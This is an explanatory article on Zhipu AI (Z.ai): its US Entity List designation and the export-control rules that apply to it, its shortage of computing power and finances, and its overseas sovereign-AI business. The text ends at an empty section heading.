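# Zhipu AI on the US Entity List and its turn overseas as Z.ai

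## Zhipu and the US rule that listed it

Zhipu is a Chinese developer of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It calls itself Z.ai outside China, and its shares trade in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put Zhipu and nine related companies on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled items without a licence. The department said the companies advance China's military modernization. Zhipu denied this, and has since gone public, sought customers abroad and kept releasing models that anyone can download.

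Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019 out of research done there. Tang and the chairman, Liu Debing, are the key controlling shareholders, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). Zhang Peng is chief executive. Liu held 20.82% of the shares when the company floated on 8 January 2026, and etnet's *Company Information* also lists Legend, a Chinese investment group, as a major shareholder. The flotation raised $552 million and valued the company at $6.6 billion, Stockopedia reported. Linklaters, the company's lawyers, wrote in Conventus Law that eleven cornerstone investors (those who commit to buy shares before an offer opens) supplied roughly two thirds of the money, and that no large-model developer anywhere had gone public before. By late June 2026 the company's market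 value had reached $119 billion.

Zhipu has worked on its GLM (General Language Model) models since 2020, according to a company statement of 15 January 2025 reproduced in full in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *Zhipu AI*. It released GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, in 2022, the conversational ChatGLM in 2023, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus in 2024. The company sells online access to its models and runs a consumer assistant in China, Zhipu Qingyan.

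GLM-130B was an open-weight model, as are many of its successors. A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell the model's answers, or it can publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download the model, run it privately and train it further, without needing anything more from the developer or sending anything back. The developer has no practical way to withdraw a model released like this. In the week of the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, also treated open and closed models differently. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and exempted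 open ones, though BIS never enforced the framework.

### The rule of 16 January 2025

BIS announced the listing on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and published it the next day in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily journal. The rule took effect immediately. BIS did not consult beforehand, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 did not require. Shipments already on their way could still arrive under the old terms until 18 February.

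The rule added eleven Chinese companies to the list. One of them, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, is there for its work on chip-making equipment. The other ten are Zhipu's main company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine more:

- in Beijing, Lingxin Intelligent Technology, Yuanyin Intelligent Technology, Zhipu Future Technology, Zhipu Linghang Technology and Zhipu Qingyan Technology;
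- elsewhere, Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang Technology, Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology, Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu Technology and Shenzhen Zhipu Future Technology.

BIS did not explain how the ten entities are related. Lingxin and Yuanyin do not carry the Zhipu name, but both have an address in the main company's building on Zhongguancun East Road. Malay Mail (2025) described most, but not all, of the nine as Zhipu entities, while the company's statement referred to "Zhipu and its subsidiaries". Every address in the ten entries is in mainland China.

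BIS justified listing all ten companies in a single sentence, which says they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. A supplier needs a licence to send these companies any item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. This covers goods, software and technology of US origin wherever they are, as well as some foreign-made items, and includes ordinary office equipment as well as advanced chips. BIS reviews each application under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to grant the licence. The exceptions that let exporters ship many controlled goods without a licence are mostly unavailable for listed companies.

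The decision was made by the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one, or changes its entry, only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep Zhipu on the list even if all the others want it removed. Zhipu may ask for removal in writing, with supporting documents, but the restrictions stay in place while the committee considers the request. A removal takes effect only when BIS publishes it. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, shows the January 2025 rule as still in force in its entry *BIS amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations*.

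These votes depend on foreign policy as well as facts about a company. In the same rule, the committee removed three Indian nuclear institutions from the list to ease energy cooperation with India. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior" in the bureau's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). A vote to add a company also does not always lead to a listing. In June 2026 the Trump administration held off listing Zhipu's rival DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the listings, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Zhipu's presence on the list and DeepSeek's absence are therefore poor evidence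 that Zhipu is closer to the Chinese military than DeepSeek is.

### The missing evidence

The regulations allow BIS to list a company only if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS published no such facts about Zhipu. Neither the rule nor the press release identifies a military customer, a contract, a weapon or a research project.

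The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does sometimes go into detail. On the same day, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), it listed the chip designer Sophgo and related companies, writing that they supply Chinese public security bodies and might pass goods on to Huawei, the Chinese technology group already on the list. An outsider could at least try to check those claims. The sentence on Zhipu is so general that it would fit almost any capable AI laboratory whose work reaches the Chinese armed forces in some way.

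The standard is also fairly low. A significant risk of future involvement is enough, even if the company has not broken any US export rule. The listing shows only that a majority of the committee thought Zhipu met the standard.

Public comment at the time added little evidence. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) treated the listing as a consequence of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. Being close to the government is different from working for the armed forces, though in China it may make such work easier. Zhipu's origin at Tsinghua, a state university, is a similar tie. Zhipu wrote that the decision "lacks factual basis", but offered no account of its customers to support that. Neither side produced documents in January 2025 to back its assertions.

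### The footnote 4 error

Some accounts overstate the scope of the listing. Geopolitechs, for example, wrote that Zhipu had received a "footnote 4" designation, which BIS adds to certain Entity List entries to widen the meaning of "items subject to the EAR" for those companies. Their suppliers also need a licence for certain products made entirely outside the United States, because those products were made with US technology or US-designed equipment.

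The designation applies to the sixteen companies in the separate rule, including Sophgo. Fourteen are in China and two are in Singapore. Their entries carry the footnote and cite section 734.9(e)(2) of the regulations, the provision on foreign-made products. The ten Zhipu entries have no footnote and cite only section 744.11, the general ground for a listing. The two rules appear one after the other in the same issue of the Federal Register, with the same date and the same presumption of denial, which may have caused the mix-up.

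The difference is small for the most advanced AI chips, because a separate provision on foreign-made computing chips applies worldwide, whoever the buyer is, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It matters more for less advanced goods. A server component made in Asia with American tools, but with too little American content to count as a US-controlled item, can go to Zhipu without a licence, while the same component might need one to go to Sophgo.

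### What the listing restricts, and in which direction

The Entity List limits what others may supply to Zhipu, but it does not by itself forbid anyone to buy from Zhipu or use its models. The *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) state that a US company may deal with a listed entity and that listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that entity". BIS has no jurisdiction over imports into the United States, and its rules bar bank transfers to a listed company only if they finance an unlawful export.

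An American programmer who downloads the weights of a GLM model, or pays for a subscription to one, receives something from Zhipu and exports nothing to it. The Entity List does not restrict this, though other laws may restrict the use of Chinese models. The listing does apply when controlled items go to Zhipu, for instance if the programmer's employer sends it a server or proprietary source code. It can also apply inside the United States, since showing controlled technology to a Zhipu employee there may count as an export. BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag", a sign that the US party should make further checks, and many corporate lawyers will prefer to avoid such transactions.

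### What it added to the chip controls

Even before it was listed in January 2025, Zhipu could not freely buy the best American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China on 7 October 2022, and it widened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also covered overseas subsidiaries whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China. BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, so the listing had almost no immediate effect on Zhipu's access to them.

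The listing extended the licence requirement to a wider range of products. The chip controls cover certain products above set performance levels, and a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can buy many others without a licence, including slower chips, ordinary servers, software and test equipment. Zhipu needs a licence for any of these that are subject to the EAR, and should expect a refusal. Removal from the list would lift this extra requirement, but the chip controls would still apply.

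A year later the listing began to matter for advanced chips as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of the Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre chip, and its equivalents. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. Two further conditions affect Zhipu. The exporter must certify that the controls on particular end users, which include the Entity List, do not prohibit the transaction. The buyer in China must also keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and BIS gives parties prohibited under the same part of the regulations as an example.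 An unlisted Chinese developer can therefore apply for H200s with some hope, or rent time on those of a Chinese cloud company, but on a plain reading of the rule Zhipu can do neither.

### The Affiliates Rule and a subsidiary in Singapore

The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the companies it names. BIS changed this with the Affiliates Rule. Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* dates the rule to 29 September 2025 and calls it a marked break with earlier policy. The rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50%, directly or through other firms. Their holdings are added together, so if Zhipu had 30% of a joint venture and another listed company had 20%, the venture would be covered.

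The rule applied for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension notice (Federal Register, 2025) provided that the rule would return automatically when the year ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again.

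Suppose a Singapore company wholly owned by Zhipu, separately incorporated and not named on the list, wants to buy ordinary American servers for its office. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, Zhipu's listing does not extend to the subsidiary, so the supplier needs no Entity List licence. The supplier must still make sure that the servers will not go on to Zhipu in Beijing, since a subsidiary that acts as a front is probably breaking the law. It must also check that the Singapore business is a separate company, since a branch counts as part of Zhipu. If the rule were in force, Zhipu's 100% stake would be well over the threshold, so the supplier would need a licence and could expect a refusal. BIS could reach the same result now by adding the subsidiary to the list by name, as it did with Sophgo's company in Singapore.

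Either way, exporting advanced AI chips to the subsidiary requires a licence, because its ultimate parent is in China. BIS had moved part of this requirement into the AI diffusion framework, and when it said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, some exporters began to doubt that the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it had never lapsed, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The more lenient policy on the H200 does not help the subsidiary, because it covers only users in China and Macau. Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

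### The remote-access rule

A Chinese developer that could not import advanced chips could get around the controls by renting time on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, without the chips ever going to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to close this route with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), BIS wrote that it wanted to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

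A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses for chips, at one data centre or across several that work as one. Chips of the H200 class rate below 21,000 units each, so it takes more than 570 of them to exceed that threshold, which is a sizeable cluster but a small one for training a leading model. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and it reviews applications case by case.

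Under the same rule, advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil need a licence in any case, unless they are going to a company headquartered in the United States. The hypothetical subsidiary therefore faces a second obstacle to buying the chips, and the ultimate-parent test is an obstacle to renting them.

The remote-access rule does not depend on the Entity List. It applies to DeepSeek and Zhipu on the same terms, so Zhipu would lose the same computing power under the rule even if it had not been listed. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the details may still change. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims in the rule contestable, specifically those about the legal position of data centres that were already renting to Chinese customers. Those data centres have 90 days from the start of the rule, until 17 February 2027, to obtain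 a licence if they want to continue renting to them.

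## The company's response and the effect on its computing power

Zhipu replied on 15 January 2025, the day BIS announced the listing. In an unsigned statement, which Geopolitechs reproduced, the company said that the decision had no factual basis and that being added to the Entity List "will not materially affect our business". The only reason it gave for this confidence was that it has the core technology for large models from end to end. It also promised to keep competing abroad and to maintain the highest safety standards. In May 2024 it had become the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul.

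Zhipu's reason does not really address the listing, which restricts what suppliers may send to the company. A company can own all of its training code and still lack the chips to run it, and Zhipu's statement did not mention chips or computing power. The older chip controls, which Bloomberg (2025) pointed to at the time, are a better reason to expect little effect from the listing, because they had already done most of the harm.

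Zhipu should be safe whatever the US does next if its own technology protects it. But if the listing was harmless only because chip controls were already in place, it starts to hurt the company once the US relaxes those controls for other Chinese buyers, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

### Zhang Peng on chips and the business model

Zhang Peng, the chief executive, has discussed computing power at length with Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investors' site Xueqiu. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* presents the conversation in English. The text is undated, but Zhang mentions foreign social media users who moved to a Chinese platform "last year". If he means the TikTok users who joined Xiaohongshu in January 2025, he was speaking in 2026. Neither man mentions the Entity List, even when they discuss competition between the United States and China.

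Fang asked whether computing power, data or algorithms hold AI back most. Zhang replied that the answer keeps changing. Researchers first focused on algorithms, then feared running out of data, then computing power, and some now suspect that algorithms are the main limit again. Zhang was fairly relaxed about computing power, because "Nvidia keeps producing more chips, so compute becomes more available". He was describing the whole industry, but the remark is odd because the company he heads cannot freely buy the best of those chips.

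Zhang was more direct about Zhipu's Chinese rivals, and conceded that the company cannot match the big internet platforms' spending on computing power. He attributed this to money and did not mention American policy. He believes Zhipu makes up for it with better algorithms and more patience. He said one large platform had pushed its model team into selling too early, failed, and replaced the team.

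Zhipu settled on its business model, which it calls model-as-a-service, around 2020 or 2021. It sells access to its models to businesses and developers, and is not currently focused on consumers. Zhang expects such models to become infrastructure, as standardized and cheap as electricity or water. He said Zhipu's clients include nine of China's ten largest internet companies and Samsung, which runs Zhipu's models on its phones.

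Zhipu needs more chips as its online business grows, because it must supply the computing power for customers who use its models over the internet, while those who install a model on their own computers supply their own chips. Installations on customers' premises still brought in 73.7% of revenue in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The online share rose to 26.3%, from 15.5% the year before, and online revenue almost quadrupled.

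### What Zhipu told investors about the listing

Before its flotation in Hong Kong, where directors are liable for false statements in a prospectus, Zhipu had to address the Entity List again for investors. It described the nine other companies as its subsidiaries and repeated that being on the list had caused no material harm, but gave a different reason. It wrote that it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR from 2022 to June 2025, so a restriction on supplying such items had not harmed it. The directors also expected no material harm in the near future, assuming that Washington did not expand the EAR restrictions or list more entities. The company's sanctions lawyers agreed, but their advice adds little because it relies on the company's own account of what it uses.

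Nvidia's data-centre chips are subject to the EAR, so Zhipu's claim about EAR items, read literally, means that it built several generations of models without relying on any of these chips. Zhipu may instead have excluded rented computing, on the ground that the owner of a data centre receives the chips and the tenant only buys a service. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* gives this reading some support, since it found that Zhipu's prospectus presents computing resources as coming mostly from outside providers. But it also found that some of Zhipu's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 came from suppliers of computing hardware. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was more open, stating in its own prospectus that it has no training clusters and rents from cloud companies in China and Singapore. Zhipu disclosed too little for an outsider to work out which chips it trained on.

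Zhipu's accounts suggest that it could still get more computing power after the listing. Its research and development spending rose by 86% in the first half of 2025, to RMB1.59 billion, which it attributed partly to buying substantially more computing services and hardware. Its largest supplier accounted for 13.4% of purchases in those six months, down from 33.1% in 2022, so it did not depend heavily on one seller. Zhipu still counted its reliance on outside computing providers among its main business risks, because an interruption or a price rise could hurt it.

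The directors assumed in their forecast that the EAR restrictions would not expand. The remote-access rule of November 2026 expanded them, so the forecast can no longer be cited as the company's view of its present position, though it may still be correct.

### Short of computing power

In its annual results, Zhipu wrote that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026. It attributed this to the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models carry out long tasks for a user. Such a program may call a model hundreds of times for one job, so one user can need far more computing power than someone asking a chatbot questions.

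Zhipu responded partly by raising prices. In February it raised the price of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, by 30% and ended the discount for new buyers. By March it was charging 83% more than at the end of 2025 for access through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The company presented these increases as proof that customers value a better model, but sellers also raise prices when they cannot serve everyone. Zhipu also restricted sales of the Coding Plan, and reopened them on 31 July only after reviewing and raising the price, according to TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). Registered API users had grown by about two million since early July.

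According to the same report, which credits the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhipu has newly activated more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Training a model is usually harder to move to new hardware, because thousands of chips must work on a single job for weeks and constantly exchange results. A company can spread inference over many smaller groups of machines.

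Zhipu's own account of Chinese chips is also about inference. The company told shareholders that its engineers had rewritten low-level software so that GLM-5, its main model of early 2026, ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best international ones. It gave no measurements to support this, and it did not say in that statement that it had trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips. Running customers' requests on Chinese chips could still help with training by freeing whatever better chips the company has access to.

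Zhipu is also considering a chip of its own. Three people with direct knowledge of the plan told The Information, a technology news site, that the company had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese chip design houses about a processor suited to its models. Two of them said Zhipu had not yet chosen a designer. The Information reported that surging demand and US export controls had made computing power a growing constraint. A new chip usually takes years to reach production, so this one would not ease the present shortage.

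Zhipu's capital expenditure, the money it spends on lasting assets such as servers, fell by 83.8% to RMB74.7 million in 2025. The listing may have caused the drop by preventing the company from buying American servers, but Zhipu may also have preferred to rent computing power, as MiniMax does by choice. Its fees for computing services rose in the same year and were the main reason its cost of sales more than tripled.

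### Losses and new money

Zhipu lost RMB4.72 billion (more than $650 million) in 2025, on revenue of RMB724 million. It had lost RMB2.96 billion in 2024. Part of the 2025 loss was only on paper, because accounting rules required the company to record changes in the value of instruments it had issued to early investors. Excluding these changes and some other items, such as share awards to staff, it lost RMB3.18 billion. It spent almost exactly that much on research and development, over four times its revenue.

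The company has paid for this by selling shares. Its flotation raised HK$4.9 billion (about $630 million) after costs, including extra shares sold in February 2026, and it had spent over 93% of the money by the end of June. On 9 July it arranged to sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) puts the maximum proceeds at HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) and lists buying or renting computing services among the first uses. The company agreed not to issue more shares, except to staff, without the placing agent's consent until 60 days after the sale closed, or 11 September if it closed on 13 July as scheduled. Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* reported in June 2026 that the company also planned to raise RMB15 billion through a listing in Shanghai.

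The July price was nearly fourteen times the flotation price, so the Entity List had evidently not deterred investors. Zhipu even offered the shares to large institutions in the United States, which the Entity List does not forbid. With enough money, Zhipu can buy a good deal of Chinese computing power or rent time in a data centre, but it still needs a licence for American chips.

### The late GLM-5.5

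In early December 2026, a report was still circulating that the remote-access rule may delay new models from Zhipu and its rival Moonshot AI. One version appeared in Easy Mandarin News' *The U.S. Tightens Restrictions on Computing Power* (2026), a short item for people learning Chinese. The story appears to go back to a Reuters article of 26 November, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) retold it in some detail in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*.

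According to this account, Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date and then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new restrictions on computing power could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing and much smaller model. Neither Zhipu nor Moonshot answered Reuters' request for comment.

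Some retellings state this more firmly. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, stated in the headline that GLM-5.5 had slipped into 2027, but the article gives this only as a possibility.

The original Reuters story also gives a cause other than the remote-access rule. One source attributed the delay partly to measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder, and the source described their defences as increasingly effective. In September Anthropic had reported nearly 200 million conversations with its Claude models that it suspected were used for distillation, and had named Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies responsible. A developer that loses this material has to find or make other training data, however many chips it has.

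The dates also suggest that the rule is a better explanation for a possible further delay than for the first one. It had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its story, and data centres already renting to Chinese companies still had most of their 90 days to obtain a licence. A model due in November and still in training late that month was probably behind schedule before the rule could have much effect, although some suppliers may have pulled back early in anticipation.

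### Separating the listing from the chip controls

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is not on the Entity List, but its position looks worse than Zhipu's. It rents its computing power for training, preferably abroad. Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites The Information. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it lost all its foreign computing power, it expects that interval would grow to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The people who spoke to Reuters said Chinese data centres could not make up the difference.

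Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, rented more capacity in Europe and planned talks about training on Chinese chips, 陳 reported. It made these changes even though any American supplier may still sell it ordinary goods.

A Chinese developer can run short of computing power without being on the Entity List, so Zhipu's shortage is weak evidence that the listing caused it. The timing also counts against that explanation, because the shortage began thirteen months after the listing, when OpenClaw drove up demand. MLex had expected the listing to affect business confidence and international cooperation, but Zhipu's revenue grew by 132% in the first year after it. The company's accounts cannot rule out that revenue would have grown faster without the listing.

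The comparison does not rule out an effect from the listing, because the two companies differ in other ways. Zhipu was adapting its models to Chinese chips by early 2026, whereas Moonshot was still relying on foreign data centres in the second half of the year. The listing may have pushed Zhipu to act sooner, and so left it better prepared for the remote-access rule. Zhipu may equally have adapted its models because Chinese chips were the ones it could get in quantity.

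Better evidence would be a supplier that served Moonshot but turned Zhipu away, but none of the reports on the shortage names one. Such a case would most likely involve the H200, because the January 2026 policy is open to Moonshot but apparently not to Zhipu. If unlisted developers obtain many H200s and train better models on them, Zhipu will have a disadvantage that the general chip controls do not explain.

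## The Z.ai name and the business abroad

The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to Zhipu, but it does not stop Zhipu from selling its models abroad. The company opened the Z.ai website in April 2025, three months after the listing, and by the summer it was using that name for its business outside China.

Zixuan Li, who runs Zhipu's partnerships abroad, explained the new name without mentioning the Entity List in *Z.ai/ Zhipu*, a December 2025 interview with the newsletter aiproem. He said "Zhipu" is hard to pronounce, and so is THUDM, the name of the Tsinghua data-mining group under which programmers first knew the company. The company also wanted a name that doubled as its web address. Asked whether the new name was part of a push to go global, Li said this had "played an important role". DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models had become famous abroad, and people in China took that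 as proof that these models were the best.

The company has also changed its registered English name. BIS listed it as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and it became Knowledge Atlas Technology in March 2025, when it converted into a joint-stock company. It has since become Z.AI Co., Ltd., the name it used at the end of August 2026 on its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Changing its name does not take a company off the Entity List, and the Chinese name on the firm's announcements still includes "Zhipu Huazhang".

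### The listing and the turn abroad

No Zhipu executive appears to have said in public that the listing pushed the company abroad, and the dates suggest that it was not the main cause. Before its flotation, Zhipu gave investors a regional breakdown of its on-premises revenue, which it earns by installing models on customers' own computers:

| On-premises revenue, RMB million | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
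|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 262.5 | 143.0 |
| Southeast Asia (including Malaysia and Singapore) | 1.1 | 17.9 |
| Hong Kong | 0.4 | 0 |
| Others (including the United States) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 263.9 | 161.8 |

All of Zhipu's 2024 revenue from outside mainland China came in the second half of the year, so the foreign business already existed when BIS listed the company, but it was new and very small. Sales in Southeast Asia then grew more than sixteenfold. Zhipu may have agreed some of the early 2025 sales in 2024, before the listing, because it records on-premises revenue only when a customer accepts the finished system.

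Zhipu also had commercial reasons to look abroad. Its chairman, Liu Debing, told Bloomberg TV that fierce competition had already driven prices down in China, and that foreign customers would see the value of paying a seventh of what rivals charge, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Li gave aiproem the more technical reason that customers in many time zones spread demand for computing power over the day, while a service with users in only one region is busy at some hours and little used at night.

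The listing may still have affected where Zhipu looks for customers. A company that Washington links to the Chinese military will find it harder to sell to the United States and its close allies than to governments that deal with both the United States and China. There is no direct evidence that Zhipu chose its markets for this reason, and it already had its first foreign customers, in Southeast Asia, before the listing. Foreign subsidiaries can buy some American goods that Zhipu cannot, at least while the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, but this is more a reason to open an office abroad than to seek customers there.

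### Sovereign AI for governments

Zhipu has two businesses abroad. One sells sovereign AI, meaning systems that a state controls and runs, usually on computers in its own territory. The other sells access to Zhipu's models over the internet, mostly to programmers.

Carol Lin (Lin Chaoting) presented the first business in April 2025 at GITEX Asia, a technology conference in Singapore. She was then vice president of Zhipu's Global Business Center and had worked at Dell, HP and Amazon Web Services, according to MWC Barcelona's *Lin Chaotin*. Reuters' *Ahead of IPO, Zhipu AI partners Alibaba Cloud for overseas expansion* reported her saying that Zhipu was offering to help governments around the world launch their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The company had offices in the Middle East, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Malaysia, and was running joint "innovation centers"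 in several Asian countries, including Indonesia and Vietnam.

Zhipu typically charges for this work by the project, with a one-time licence fee for the model and further fees for adapting it and installing it on the customer's computers. Li told aiproem that customers outside China and the United States want to keep their data as private as possible. Some also want to train the model further and offer it to their citizens under their own name. Zhipu accepts this, although few users will then know that the model is Zhipu's. Li finds the American market much simpler because the company can just sell access to a model there.

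Zhipu is also trying an arrangement in which the foreign owner of a computing platform runs Zhipu's models and the two share the revenue. Knowledge Atlas Technology mentioned the arrangement in its 2025 results, where it described its sovereign AI business as exporting "national-level large model infrastructure". It did not name a partner or give any terms.

There is similarly little detail about the partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which Zhipu presented in April 2025 as a way to expand abroad. Alibaba competes with Zhipu in China, but it has a cloud business and Zhipu does not, so Zhipu could use Alibaba's data centres to reach customers in countries where Zhipu has no computers of its own.

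The following month, a company representative said that Zhipu expected China's Belt and Road Initiative to help it expand, but the representative would not elaborate, Jiang reported in *China's Zhipu eyes expansion via Belt and Road Initiative*. Under the initiative, China has infrastructure agreements with about 150 countries, and much of the work is large projects backed by the Chinese state. By January 2026 Zhipu was leading an "International Alliance for Independent Large Model Co-construction", which CGTN described as a partnership with ten Southeast Asian countries and ten Belt and Road countries. CGTN did not say which ministries or companies had joined, or whether any of them had bought anything.

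### The Malaysian platform

Zhipu's overseas government business is most developed in Malaysia. Around the end of 2025, Zhipu announced that a national model-as-a-service platform and the Z·UM AI Lab, which trains AI specialists, had begun operating there. Pandaily's *Zhipu Advances Malaysia’s Sovereign AI Initiative* (2026) gives the fullest description of the two projects.

The platform combines the two kinds of business. Zhipu supplies open-weight models, adapted to Malay, English and Chinese and to local culture, and the platform provides them as a service to users in Malaysia. Zhipu says the design gives Malaysia full control of the system and its data. This claim is more believable than it would be for a closed model, because Zhipu cannot withdraw open weights. Malaysia would still depend on Zhipu or another developer for better models later.

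Zhipu intends the platform for government offices, companies, researchers and schools, but it has not said how many people use it. The announcement also did not identify the hardware. If the platform uses American chips, its expansion depends partly on US approval, because of the new licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia. A platform running on Huawei chips would be Chinese from the processor to the model. "UM" is the usual abbreviation for Universiti Malaya, in Kuala Lumpur, but Pandaily did not name a partner for the laboratory.

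### OpenAI's account of the government contracts

In June 2025, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, wrote that Zhipu had made notable progress in winning government contracts. According to Reuters, OpenAI said Zhipu was supplying governments and state-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. The products included infrastructure for sovereign language models and private hardware provided jointly with Huawei. OpenAI believed Zhipu aimed to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before American or European companies could do the same with theirs.

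OpenAI competes for the same customers through OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments develop "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with the US government. It gains if Washington and other governments come to see a rival's sales as a strategic threat. That does not make its account false, and a competitor may well hear about contracts before journalists do.

According to Zhipu's later disclosures, its on-premises revenue from outside China and Southeast Asia was RMB860,000 (about $120,000) in the first half of 2025, and at least some of that came from the United States. Zhipu had therefore installed very little in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya by the end of June, though it may have signed contracts there that it had not yet carried out. Its larger on-premises revenue from Southeast Asia fits better with what OpenAI wrote about Malaysia and Singapore.

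OpenAI also described Zhipu as backed by the Chinese Communist Party and put state investment in the company at more than $1.4 billion. That figure looks too high, because Zhipu told investors in late 2025 that it had raised a little over RMB8.36 billion, about $1.2 billion, in eight rounds from state and private investors combined. OpenAI may have counted loans, or money investors had promised but not yet paid.

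Zhipu has taken state money, including RMB300 million from the city of Chengdu in March 2025, as Reuters reported. The Party controls the Chinese state, so "backed by the Party" is a defensible description of such funding, but the funding does not establish that the Party directs Zhipu's foreign sales. OpenAI's concern also differed from the one BIS gave for the listing. Washington might worry for several reasons if a government ministry in Nairobi used a Chinese model, but that use would not show whether Zhipu works for the Chinese armed forces.

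The reports on these government deals do not quote any buyers. The information about Malaysia comes from Zhipu's announcement, and the longer list of countries comes from a competitor. The revenue from Malaysia and Singapore is the best evidence that someone bought and accepted an installed system, but Zhipu did not say whether those customers were governments or private companies. The Malaysian platform and the contracts in the other four countries should therefore count as announced rather than confirmed.

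When Zhipu went public, CGTN cited OpenAI's warning as recognition that the company was a major rival in sovereign AI.

### Li and the foreign developers

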